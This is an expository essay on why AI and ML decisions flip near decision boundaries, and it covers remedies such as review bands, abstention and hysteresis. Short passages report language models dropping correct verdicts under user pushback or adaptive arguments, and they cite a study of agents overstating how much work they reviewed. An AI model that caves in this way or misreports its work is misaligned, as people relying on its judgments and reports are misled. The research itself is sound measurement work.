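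Verdicts vary mainly in a minority of cases. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, judge 50 pairs of replies ten times each. The *temperature*, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, was set to 0, so the model should always have chosen the most probable word. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 of the pairs. On the other ten, two runs on the same pair disagreed about 32% of the time, or 6.4% across all 50 pairs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Jev, a model that returns a probability for its verdict. Every verdict that changed over five runs had an average probability within 0.1 of 0.5.

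Studies also measure variation in different ways. Suppose ten runs of one claim give eight approvals and two refusals. The most common answer accounts for 80% of the runs, and two runs chosen at random disagree 36% of the time. A study that counts a claim as unstable unless every run gives the same answer would count this one, and it tends to find more unstable claims as the number of runs increases. If a claim has a 5% chance of refusal on each run, two runs disagree less than 10% of the time, but 20 runs have a 64% chance of including both answers.

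### Blame in everyday conflicts

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests how much a story's presentation affects moral judgments. It uses 2,939 dilemmas posted in early 2025 on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The four models tested were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, all now old. They could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

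Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote 11 edited versions of each dilemma. Three had surface edits: a missing sentence, a changed trivial detail, or an added remark on a topic such as the weather. Two changed the point of view, either retelling the story in the third person or keeping the first person but removing the forum's slang. The other six added persuasive content, such as a remark that most people thought the narrator had overreacted. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited dilemmas. Both found the central conflict intact in every one, and 94% passed all five checks, which also covered unintended changes and natural wording.

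| Model | Noise floor | Surface edits | Persuasive edits | Changed point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of surface edits is largely within the noise floor, but the two columns measure different things. The noise floor is the share of dilemmas on which three identical runs were not unanimous. A flip means that one run of the edited text differed from the most common verdict of those three runs. Suppose a model gives its usual verdict 90% of the time and one other verdict 10% of the time. Three runs then fail to agree 27% of the time, but a fourth run differs from their most common verdict only 12% of the time.

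When only two verdicts compete, the second figure is always between one third and two thirds of the first. A comparable noise floor for all four models would therefore be about 3 to 6%, and surface edits probably added 2 to 5 points. GPT-4.1's flip rate is well above even the uncorrected noise floor. The correction also makes the effect of point of view look larger.

Retelling the story in the third person flipped 27.3% of verdicts, and the new first-person version flipped 21.3%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that such a retelling can subtly change how responsible someone seems, so some of these flips may be reasonable. Across all 11 edits, 58% of flips changed whether the narrator was to blame.

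Flips after persuasive edits are harder to classify as faults, because the edits add information. Some of these edits also had the opposite of their intended effect. In one dilemma, a man questioned his girlfriend's wish for a cup of tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one at first. When he said he didn't think he was in the wrong, instead of asking whether he was, three of the four switched to blaming him.

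### Asking for the verdict in a different way

The form of the request had a larger effect than most of the edits. On 100 unedited dilemmas, asking for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%, ranging from 11% for Claude to 39% for GPT-4.1. When the models were given only the story and not asked for a verdict, 55.0% changed. Verdicts blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, because the models mostly offered sympathy and practical advice.

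The 55.0% figure depends partly on interpretation, because another model had to infer a verdict from each piece of free-form advice. When two people did the same for 100 replies, they agreed on only 66% of them. They agreed on 89% when they only had to judge whether the reply blamed the narrator.

The sample also had a larger share of easily flipped verdicts than the full collection. The researchers chose equal numbers of dilemmas for each of four verdicts, but in the full collection more than half of the verdicts were that the other party was to blame, and those were the least likely to flip. The 22% and 55% therefore can't be compared directly with the 7.5% for surface edits. Four models designed to reason at length before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still flipped 19.4% of the time in a larger sample chosen the same way.

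### Legal questions

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) found that language models' legal judgments can depend partly on chance. They started with 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one of the judges had dissented. OpenAI's o1 summarized each case in five paragraphs, changed the names and gave both sides' arguments equal strength. The researchers then asked each of three models 20 times which party should win each case, with the temperature at 0 and every other available setting chosen to minimize randomness.

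Among three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A single differing answer was enough to count a question as unstable, so these rates rise with the number of runs. On many of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini, nearly all runs gave the same answer. The cases were also hard enough to divide the judges, so the rates for routine legal questions would probably be lower.

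A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The answers differed in how much weight they gave the competing interests. The three models were mostly unstable on different questions. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three, though that is more than the 11 or 12 expected if the models' instability were unrelated. So a case that divides judges may not be close to every model's decision boundary.

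Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, changed the form of the question instead. American judges often ask how an ordinary person would understand a word in a law or contract, and one federal judge has consulted language models about the meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance dispute. The researchers asked models in nine ways whether the policy covered the loss in each of 138 invented insurance disputes. Some forms were simple, such as "yes or no?" and "no or yes?". Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that the person was, or was not, covered.

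Testing 15 models produced 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute, and all nine forms of the question led to the same conclusion in only nine of them. This result needs careful reading because the newest and largest commercial model was GPT-4, from 2023, and several of the others had never been trained to follow instructions. Some models also answered "yes" or "no" almost regardless of the dispute. A model that answers "yes" both to "is John covered?" and to "is John not covered?" appears to flip, although its answers may not reflect any assessment of the policy. Being asked whether you disagree that John is not covered is confusing for people too. But when the four forms that most often produced the odd answer out were excluded, the other five still agreed in only a third of cases.

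Purushothama and colleagues point out that a party to a lawsuit could try different forms of a question until a model gave the answer they wanted. A test that used only one form of the question would not reveal this.

### Why identical runs differ

A temperature of 0 should remove chance, but some remains because of rounding: the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the rounded total. If totals are rounded to three significant digits, 1,230 plus 4 gives 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,230 plus 8, which rounds to 1,240.

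Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) explains why the order in which numbers are added changes between identical requests. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Programs add numbers in a different order for batches of different sizes, so other people's requests can slightly alter the scores the model gives to possible next words. This usually has no visible effect, but when two words are almost tied, it can change which one ranks first. The model then chooses every later word based on different text.

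Thinking Machines asked a large open model 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 word pieces, after which 992 said he was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch of requests being processed together, all 1,000 texts were the same. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten calculations took 42 seconds instead of 26.

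Someone who runs their own model can therefore reduce the noise floor to zero, though the model will run more slowly. Identical prompts then always get the same decision, but borderline cases stay just as close to the decision boundary, so changing one word in the prompt can still flip the decision.

### Flips in compressed models

Companies often compress a model by storing its parameters with fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run. This changes the model rather than the input, but it flips decisions for the same reason that rounding does. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (October 2026), Felicio compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies. At each position in a text, she checked whether the original and the copy ranked the same word first.

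The number of flips depends on how far the margins move and how many of them are close to zero. For small changes, it is approximately

$$\text{flip rate} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\overline{|\Delta g|}$$

where $\overline{|\Delta g|}$ is the average movement of the margin and $\rho$ is the share of positions per unit of margin near zero. Suppose 10% of positions lie within each unit of margin there, and compression moves margins by 0.2 on average. About 2% of positions are then close enough to flip, but only half of the movements are towards the boundary, so the flip rate is about 1%. In the models Felicio studied, compression did push margins down about as often as up. Exact ties between the two leading words also occurred at 0.15% to 6.21% of steps, because the models stored their scores coarsely.

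Felicio also found a simple way to predict the flip rate from the *total variation* between the two models' probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v) - q(v)|$$

Here $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities that the original and the copy give to word $v$. If the original gives "approve" 55% and "refuse" 45%, and the copy gives them 52% and 48%, the total variation is 0.03. Copies with an average total variation of 0.03 over a text had a flip rate of about 3%. The median ratio between the two was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. Developers more often report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a less reliable guide to the flip rate. When Felicio compared copies of different models on different texts, the divergence gave the better score to the copy with more flips in 11% of cases, compared with 1% for total variation.

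These flips are changes in single words. Some barely affect the meaning, such as "New York City" in place of "Queens, New York", but one changed word early in a legal analysis may lead to the opposite verdict. A lender that replaces its model with a compressed copy should therefore also compare the final decisions.

### How irrelevant text moves the margin

Extra text in a prompt can push many margins in the same direction. In August 2026, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, asked models yes-or-no questions about pictures, with and without an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia. They defined the margin as the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", so a positive margin means "yes". If $m_0$ is the margin without the sentence and $m_c$ the margin with it, then approximately

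$$m_c = a\,m_0 + b$$

The sentence rescales every margin by $a$ and shifts it by $b$. If $a = 0.8$ and $b = -0.4$, for example:

| Margin without the sentence | Margin with it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.2 | Stays "yes" |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | Stays "yes" |
| 0.4 | −0.08 | Flips to "no" |
| −0.4 | −0.72 | Stays "no" |

The new margin is zero when $m_0 = -b/a = 0.5$, so every "yes" with a margin below 0.5 flips and none of the "no" answers do. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, a margin of 0.5 means a 62% probability of "yes".

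The measured shifts were larger than this. For LLaVA-1.5, a small model from 2023, $a$ was 0.55 and $b$ was −1.05 on questions about whether an object was in the picture. That moves the boundary to 1.9, which corresponds to a "yes" with a probability of 87%. Only 2.3% of its answers on that test flipped, presumably because few of its margins were that small. Across the four models and four sets of questions, the flip rate ranged from 2.3% to 20.5%. It reached 42% when the prompt introduced the sentence as a caption that might describe the picture, but that gives a model some reason to use the sentence.

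Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because a language model divides a fixed amount of attention among all the parts of its input. An added sentence takes some of that attention, so it weakens the picture's influence and adds its own. If the sentence takes 20% of the attention and on its own would produce a margin of −2, the new margin is $0.8\,m_0 + 0.2 \times (-2)$, which gives the figures in the example. This only approximates what happens inside a model, but the straight line fitted well, accounting for 74% to 90% of the variation in margins for two of the models. All four models were small and open, so the values of $a$ and $b$ are weak evidence about current commercial systems.

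Repeated runs can help find cases with small margins when a model's probabilities aren't available. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran some of their dilemmas 15 times. In their statistical model, dilemmas whose verdicts varied widely were about twice as likely to flip after an edit as those with nearly unanimous verdicts.

Cases far from the boundary can account for many flips because there are so many of them. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 11 frontier models by adding a line in which the user disputes the model's answer. They compared each conversation with a copy that lacked this line, so ordinary variation affected both. The line caused flips at several times the rate near a model's boundary, but items the model was certain about made up about half of the total where the effect was greatest. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 10% of cases are near the boundary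 and 18% of those flip, they contribute 1.8 flips per 100 cases. If only 2% of the other 90% flip, they also contribute 1.8.

### Flips that come from the scoring

Some reported flips are errors by the program that reads the answers. Suppose the program looks for "A" or "B", and a model that correctly answered "A" replies "the first option" when the question is reworded. The program marks the second reply wrong, although the model's choice hasn't changed.

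Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that the scoring method explains much of the sensitivity in earlier studies. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, each with 12 versions of the instructions, and scored the results in two ways. The traditional method compares the probabilities of the answer options or searches the reply for an exact match. The second method gives the full reply to another language model, which decides whether it means the same as the correct answer. For the small model Gemma 2 on a set of science questions, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the traditional method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the second method, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the models also became much more stable.

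Using a language model as a judge adds some variation, but people who scored a sample of the replies largely agreed with it. For maths problems, a traditional scoring program that recognized equivalent expressions found about as little sensitivity as the language model did. A study that reports large swings in accuracy should therefore show that its scoring method handles differently worded answers correctly.

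The critique is less convincing for individual decisions. People scored the answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 versions of the instructions. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong, which Hua and colleagues regard as high agreement. For the other 27%, whether the answer was right depended on the version of the instructions. That share was 48% for the hardest science questions. Requiring 12 identical results is strict, and the seven models date from 2025 or earlier, but scoring errors can't explain these changes because people did the scoring.

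In a deployed system, a reply that the next program misreads is also a real failure. An agency should test with the same program that will process its claims, then check by hand how many flips that program causes.

### Models of 2026

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, measures the noise floor and the effect of a meaningless edit in the same way for nine newer models. The tasks included judging whether a text was toxic and whether a person had written it. The researchers repeated each request ten times unchanged, then ten times with a different string of 64 random characters in the system prompt, marked as something to ignore. The table gives the share of repeats that differed from the model's first verdict.

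| Model | Identical request | With random characters | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 1.1% | 2.4% | 1.3 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.1% | 5.7% | 3.6 |
| Grok 4.1 | 3.1% | 4.9% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7% | 4.1% | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 4.6% | 6.6% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 9.9% | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 8.8% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.4% | 7.0% | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Reasoning | 11.7% | 11.8% | 0.1 |

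Grok 4.1 Reasoning has the highest raw flip rate with random characters added but the lowest excess over its noise floor, because its verdicts varied almost as much without them. Some of the differences between noise floors may come from the settings, since the researchers set the temperature to 0 only where a model allowed it. Differences of about a point may also be chance.

Later models still vary on some tasks. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) ran 26 prompts ten times each through a system that looks for security flaws in AI-written code. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, the most common verdict accounted for 80% to 84% of the runs, depending on the configuration. Verdicts varied much less on a narrower task. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had a model read 774 records of AI agents' work eight times each and judge whether the agents had misrepresented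 how much they had reviewed. All eight verdicts agreed on 91.1% of the records, and a single verdict differed from the majority about 2.3% of the time.

A model with a noise floor of zero can still be sensitive to edits, as GPT-6 Luna Decisions was when its options were reversed. The flip rates for moral dilemmas and legal questions come from much older models, so anyone who wants to use a current model for such decisions needs to measure the rates again.

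### Test sets made of borderline cases

The choice of test cases can change a flip rate as much as the choice of model. *Jagged Judges* selected cases on which models were likely to be uncertain. For one of its six collections, in which a model judges whether a reply is harmful, it also drew 100 cases at random. It then reports how many verdicts the models reversed when each was disputed for up to ten turns.

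| How the researchers disputed the verdict | Chosen cases | Random cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 28.0% | 19.6% |
| A counterargument | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| A claim of expert authority | 20.3% | 12.4% |
| A false claim that other reviewers disagreed | 29.0% | 16.3% |
| A mixture of these | 28.2% | 19.6% |
| Arguments that another model adapted to the conversation | 69.7% | 70.3% |

The chosen cases raised the flip rate by 5 to 13 points with the scripted challenges. They made no difference with the adaptive arguments, which overturned most verdicts anyway. These challenges are a different test from harmless rewordings, and the comparison covers only one collection, but small margins should have a similar effect in both tests.

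Testing on borderline cases helps find faults and compare models because it produces more flips per run, but it overestimates how often decisions flip in practice. Suppose 10% of an agency's claims are borderline and 40% of those flip under a rewording, compared with 1% of the rest. The flip rate for all claims is $0.1 \times 40\% + 0.9 \times 1\% = 4.9\%$. In a test set where half of the claims are borderline, it is 20.5%. The agency can still use such a test set if it reports the two groups separately and weights them by their shares among real claims, estimated from a random sample.

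## What to do with borderline cases

An agency or lender that finds small input changes flipping its decisions can improve its measurements or its model, but some applicants will still be close to the cutoff. The remedies below differ in how they affect these applicants, and several help one applicant at the expense of another.

### Sending close cases to review

Suppose a lender approves applicants who score 50 or more, and each observed score is the true score plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3. An applicant whose true score is 53 deserves approval, but the lender will refuse her 16% of the time because her observed score will fall below 50.

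A *review band* is a range around the boundary in which the system passes the case on instead of deciding it. If the lender reviews every score from 44 to 56, the system refuses this applicant only when her score falls below 44, which happens 0.13% of the time. It approves her outright 16% of the time, and a person reviews her application the other 84% of the time.

If observed scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, 31% of all applications fall in the band, which is a lot to review. With better measurement that halved the error, a band from 47 to 53 would give the same protection against errors of a given likelihood, and only about 16% of applications would need review.

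The review also has to be better than the score. Reviewers who see the same figures and apply the same cut will reproduce the same mistakes. If they wrongly refuse a share $e$ of the applications that reach them from people like this applicant, her total chance of refusal is

$$0.13\% + 84\% \times e$$

which is below the original 16% only if $e$ is below about 19%. Reviewers who tossed a coin would refuse her 42% of the time, so she would be much better off with the plain cut. Reviewers do better when they have something new to go on, such as a payslip or the applicant's reply to a clarifying question. Even a second score helps if its error is independent of the first. Averaging the two would reduce her chance of refusal to about 8%.

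### The edges of the band

One objection is that the band has its own edges, a problem Lamport's driver at the railway line also faces. An applicant who scores 55.9 waits for a review while one who scores 56.1 gets the loan, even though the difference between their scores is well within the error.

A flip at 56 with the band does much less harm than a flip at 50 did under the plain cut. If the lender twice scored an applicant whose true score is exactly 50, the plain cut would give her one approval and one refusal half of the time. With the band, that would happen only about 0.1% of the time. An applicant at 56 would often get two different outcomes, but nearly always one approval and one review.

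How much this reduces the harm depends on the review. If the review takes two months and the seller of the house won't wait, the edge at 56 harms applicants nearly as much as the old cutoff did. A lender can check this by comparing the final outcomes for applicants just inside and just outside the band.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

Inspectors who check products against legal limits have long dealt with this problem. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology, uses the term *simple acceptance* for accepting any product whose measured value is within the limit. When the measured value is right at the limit, the chance of a wrong decision is about 50% whether the inspector accepts or rejects the product. Moving the cutoff away from the limit can make it rarer to accept a bad product or rarer to reject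 a good one, but it makes the other mistake more common. The gap between the limit and the new cutoff is called a *guard band*.

*Guarded acceptance* raises the cutoff to make it harder to pass, and *guarded rejection* lowers it to make it harder to fail. A common choice is to move the cutoff by two standard deviations, which for the lender means to 56 or 44. The table shows what happens to the applicant at 53, who deserves a loan, and to one at 47, who doesn't.

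| Rule | Refuses the applicant at 53 | Approves the applicant at 47 | Reviews each of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cut at 50 | 16% | 16% | Never |
| Guarded acceptance, cut at 56 | 84% | 0.13% | Never |
| Guarded rejection, cut at 44 | 0.13% | 84% | Never |
| Review from 44 to 56 | 0.13% | 0.13% | 84% |

A review band in effect combines both guard bands, and a person decides the cases that fall inside it. Anyone who can't afford reviewers has to choose which applicant to protect.

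Police face this choice when they enforce a speed limit. In an example from the guide, the limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard error of 2% of the measured speed. The police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver they fine was really over the limit, which puts the cut 3.09 standard errors above it:

$$v = \frac{100}{1 - 0.02 \times 3.09} \approx 107 \text{ km/h}$$

With the cutoff at 107, a driver who is really doing 104 will escape a fine about 93% of the time. Whether a driver close to 107 is fined can still depend on luck, but nearly all of those drivers were speeding, so the mistake is letting a guilty driver go free. A cutoff of 100 would often have led to fines for innocent drivers.

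A one-sided band can also lead to a review. Inspectors test livestock for nandrolone, a banned growth promoter that some animals produce naturally, so there is a legal threshold of 2.00 micrograms per litre. The guide's example laboratory treats a sample as suspect only at 2.37 or more, and then runs a second test to confirm the result. A lender who mainly fears wrong refusals could similarly approve everyone at 50 or above and review only scores from 44 up to 50. The applicant at 53 would have the same protection as before, and the lender would do half as many reviews.

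### Classifiers that may decline to answer

Subtraction gives the distance between a lending score and the cutoff. The equivalent distance is hard to calculate for an image network, so *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) estimates it by attacking the network at the moment of decision. If the attack finds an altered image within a distance $\gamma$ of the original that flips the decision, the network gives no answer.

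They count two kinds of error. *Natural error* is the share of unaltered cases that the network gets wrong or leaves unanswered. *Adversarial error* is the share of cases that an attacker, who can move the input by up to $\varepsilon$, can turn into a wrong answer. An unanswered case doesn't count as an adversarial error, because the attacker has failed to get the answer he wanted. Let $F(m)$ be the share of cases whose distance to the boundary is less than $m$, with the distance counted as negative if the network's answer is wrong. Then

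$$\text{natural error} = F(\gamma), \qquad \text{adversarial error} \le F(\varepsilon - \gamma)$$

The second part holds because the attacker now has to push the input across the boundary and a further distance $\gamma$ beyond it. The attacker can therefore succeed only on cases that started within $\varepsilon - \gamma$ of the boundary or were already wrong.

The earlier model gets 95% of cases right, but 12% of all cases are ones it gets right that lie within $\varepsilon$ of a flip. If it always answers, its natural error is 5% and its adversarial error can be as high as 17%. If it declines to answer within the full distance $\varepsilon$, its natural error rises to 17%, because it leaves unanswered the 12% of cases that it would have got right, and its adversarial error falls to at most 5%. Whether declining is better depends on how harmful an unanswered case is.

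*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that some tradeoff of this kind is unavoidable. If the classifier's boundary stays fixed, widening the region where it abstains always lowers the error on perturbed inputs and always raises the share of ordinary cases left undecided or wrong. The definitions make this result less surprising, since they count abstaining as an error on ordinary inputs but not on perturbed ones. The proof also doesn't establish how much one error rises as the other falls. Laidlaw and Feizi got lower errors of both kinds by training one network to classify and abstain together, instead of adding a fixed abstention band to a trained network.

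In some settings, a classifier can't be robust unless it can abstain. In *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) study an attacker who can move a network's internal description of an image any distance, but only in a random direction. A classifier that must always answer has to assign every possible description to some class. For at least one class, the attacker succeeds nearly half of the time on almost every example, because a long enough move tends to end in a region assigned to another class.

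One remedy is to answer only when the description is very close to that of a known example and to output "don't know" everywhere else. Most of the space then belongs to no class. An attacker who moves the description in a random direction will almost always miss the small regions around the examples of other classes, if the classes are well separated and the description has many dimensions. This attacker is idealized, and the result has little bearing on a lender with many applicants near the cutoff. It does explain why abstaining only in a band along the boundary may not be enough for images, where an attacker can reach points far from any real example.

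A developer can also train a system to defer by giving it examples labelled "undecided". *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a language classifier with the outputs "yes", "no" and "TBD". It was right on 82.6% of about 44,600 test cases. It did worst on "TBD", with an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.83 for "yes" and 0.85 for "no". The F1 score for "TBD" combines how many of the undecided cases the classifier found with how often its "TBD" was correct. A system trained this way can therefore be wrong about when to defer. Chandrasekaran recommends keeping the thresholds for acting outside the model and recording them with each decision, so that someone can later reconstruct why a case did or didn't go to review.

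### When retrained models disagree

A score can look decisive and still depend on which examples happened to be in the training data. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, therefore trained 101 models on random resamples of the same data and compared their answers for each person. If $B_0$ models answer "no" and $B_1$ answer "yes", with $B$ models in all, the person's *self-consistency* is

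$$1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

which is the chance that two different models from the set agree. It is 1 if all agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly.

In COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, the models split almost evenly on nearly a quarter of the people tested. Each model gives the same answer every time, but choosing which one to deploy decides those cases more or less by chance. Unlike in a usual flip, the model changes while the input stays the same, but the person affected has much the same complaint.

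Cooper and colleagues propose taking a vote among the models and giving no answer when self-consistency is below a chosen level. They set the level at 0.75, which requires at least 87 of the 101 models to agree. In a dataset about predicting people's incomes, this singled out the people whose incomes the models predicted poorly. The error rate was close to 40% among people who got no answer and about 8% among those who did, compared with 17% for a typical single model.

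Abstaining left almost half of the COMPAS cases unanswered. Combining models into groups before comparing them reduced the number of unanswered cases, but raised the error among the answered cases in the income data to 14%. In those data, men also went without an answer more often than women. Cooper and colleagues think it may be better to abstain unequally than to give one group more arbitrary predictions, and they rarely found large differences of this kind elsewhere. Their argument assumes that whoever takes over the unanswered cases has an error rate below 40%, which is plausible but needs checking. Models that agree can also be wrong, because all 101 could learn the same mistake from misleading data.

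### Separate thresholds for switching on and off

Many decisions are made repeatedly. Suppose an agency recalculates a score every month and pays a care allowance to people who score 50 or more. Someone with a true score of 50 and an independent error each month will gain or lose the allowance about six times a year.

The agency can prevent most of this by using two thresholds, which engineers call *hysteresis*. A thermostat works this way when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that it doesn't keep switching on and off. If the agency starts payments at 53 and stops them only below 47, the same person's status changes about twice a year. With thresholds of 56 and 44, it changes about once in four years.

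The stability has a drawback that a review band doesn't have. Two people who both score 50 today will be treated differently if one of them already receives the allowance. And with thresholds of 56 to start and 44 to stop, a newcomer with a true score of 53 waits about six months on average for her first payment. The agency can defend this if starting and stopping payments is harmful, for example because people sign leases relying on the allowance. It can shorten the wait by deciding first applications at a threshold of 50 or by review.

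Hysteresis is dangerous when changing a decision too late does more harm than changing it needlessly. A collision warning, for example, should turn on easily and be slow to turn off, so both thresholds should be set cautiously.

### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software had recorded. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes this sequence:

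| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car |
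| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, it expected a vehicle in a lane to follow the lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the previous positions, so it treated a woman who had been walking steadily across the road as a new object that seemed to be standing still. It assigned no goal to objects in the class "other" and treated them as stationary.

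The car had enough time to stop. At 3.9 seconds it was about 74 metres away and travelling at about 45 miles per hour. Under Uber's limits for automatic braking, a simple calculation gives a stopping distance of roughly 42 metres.

The flips alone don't explain the crash, and hysteresis might not have prevented it. Even when the classification stayed at "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a moment, the software wrongly predicted that she would travel along the next lane, because it had no class or goal that fitted someone crossing away from a crosswalk. A steadier label would have kept that wrong prediction in place, at least until the recorded positions outweighed the assumed goal. Keeping her previous positions when the label changed was the more useful remedy, because they were correct whatever she was. Uber made this change after the crash and also added crossing the road as a possible goal for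 pedestrians outside crosswalks.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake for a full second. Uber had built in this delay, called *action suppression*, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, either the software was supposed to check the hazard or the person in the driver's seat was supposed to take over. This was a kind of review, but nothing alerted the driver, and she was looking at her phone. After the delay, the software calculated that the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision. By design, it then sounded an alarm and began only a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

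The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against the inattention that automation encourages. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving, and the previous autumn it had cut the crew from two people per car to one. The pedestrian was crossing where there was no crosswalk and had drugs in her blood that can impair judgement. Arizona had supervised tests of self-driving cars too loosely.

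Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Because that version differed in several ways, the simulation doesn't show how much the retained positions contributed.

### Outcomes that change gradually

A flip does so much damage because the outcome jumps, but sometimes the outcome can be made to change gradually. Suppose the rent allowance in the earlier example is $300 a month for a two-person household with an income below $2,000. A family that earns one dollar too much loses all of it. The agency could instead pay the full $300 up to an income of $1,700, then withdraw 50 cents for every further dollar, so that payments end at $2,300. An error of $20 in the recorded income would then change the allowance by at most $10. If incomes are evenly spread between $1,700 and $2,300, the total cost stays the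 same.

This is close to Dwork and colleagues' condition for similar people, and it needs no lottery because money can be divided. But the mother on $1,850 from the earlier example would now receive $225 instead of $300. Families between $1,700 and $2,300 would also lose 50 cents of the benefit for every extra dollar they earn. Under the old rule, extra earnings reduced the benefit only at the limit, where one more dollar could end the whole payment.

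Small errors also affect more families' payments. Under the old rule, a $20 error made no difference to a family on $1,850, but under the new one it makes the payment slightly wrong. The agency would have to correct many small mistakes instead of a few big ones, and for some families the paperwork may be worse than the loss.

It also matters how much a gradual outcome changes when the input changes. The language models' investment advice could change gradually, but it still swung widely when clients changed their answer about risk. Many other outcomes can't be divided. Half a kidney transplant is useless, and a loan for half the price of a van may be too.

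### Lotteries among near-equal cases

When a good can't be divided, people can still be given a chance of getting it. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) builds on the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness, in which a person has a *claim* to a good if others owe it to her as a matter of fairness. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to the first overrides the second patient's claim, whereas a lottery gives her at least a chance. Broome adds that if people with equal claims should get equal chances, it is implausible that someone with a slightly weaker claim should get none. He concludes that people's chances should be in proportion to their claims.

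Brad Hooker objected that such a lottery can produce great unfairness. In Jain and colleagues' example, one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with the kidney and the other has a 1% chance, but the second patient occasionally wins the lottery. They respond with a *partial lottery*, which gives some places outright to the people with the strongest claims and draws lots only among people near the cutoff.

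Jain and colleagues tested a partial lottery on Swiss data about unemployed people, where the task was to offer help to the quarter most likely to stay out of work for at least a year. Picking the quarter with the highest predicted risk was right about 63% of the time. In the partial lottery, the top eighth were certain to get help, and the next quarter of people drew lots for the remaining places. This reduced the share of right choices by only 0.8%, partly because the predictions were not very good. About 44% of everyone in the data stayed out of work for at least a year, so the model had only a modest ability to tell people apart, especially near the cutoff. The researchers argue that in such cases the accuracy a lottery seems to sacrifice may be illusory.

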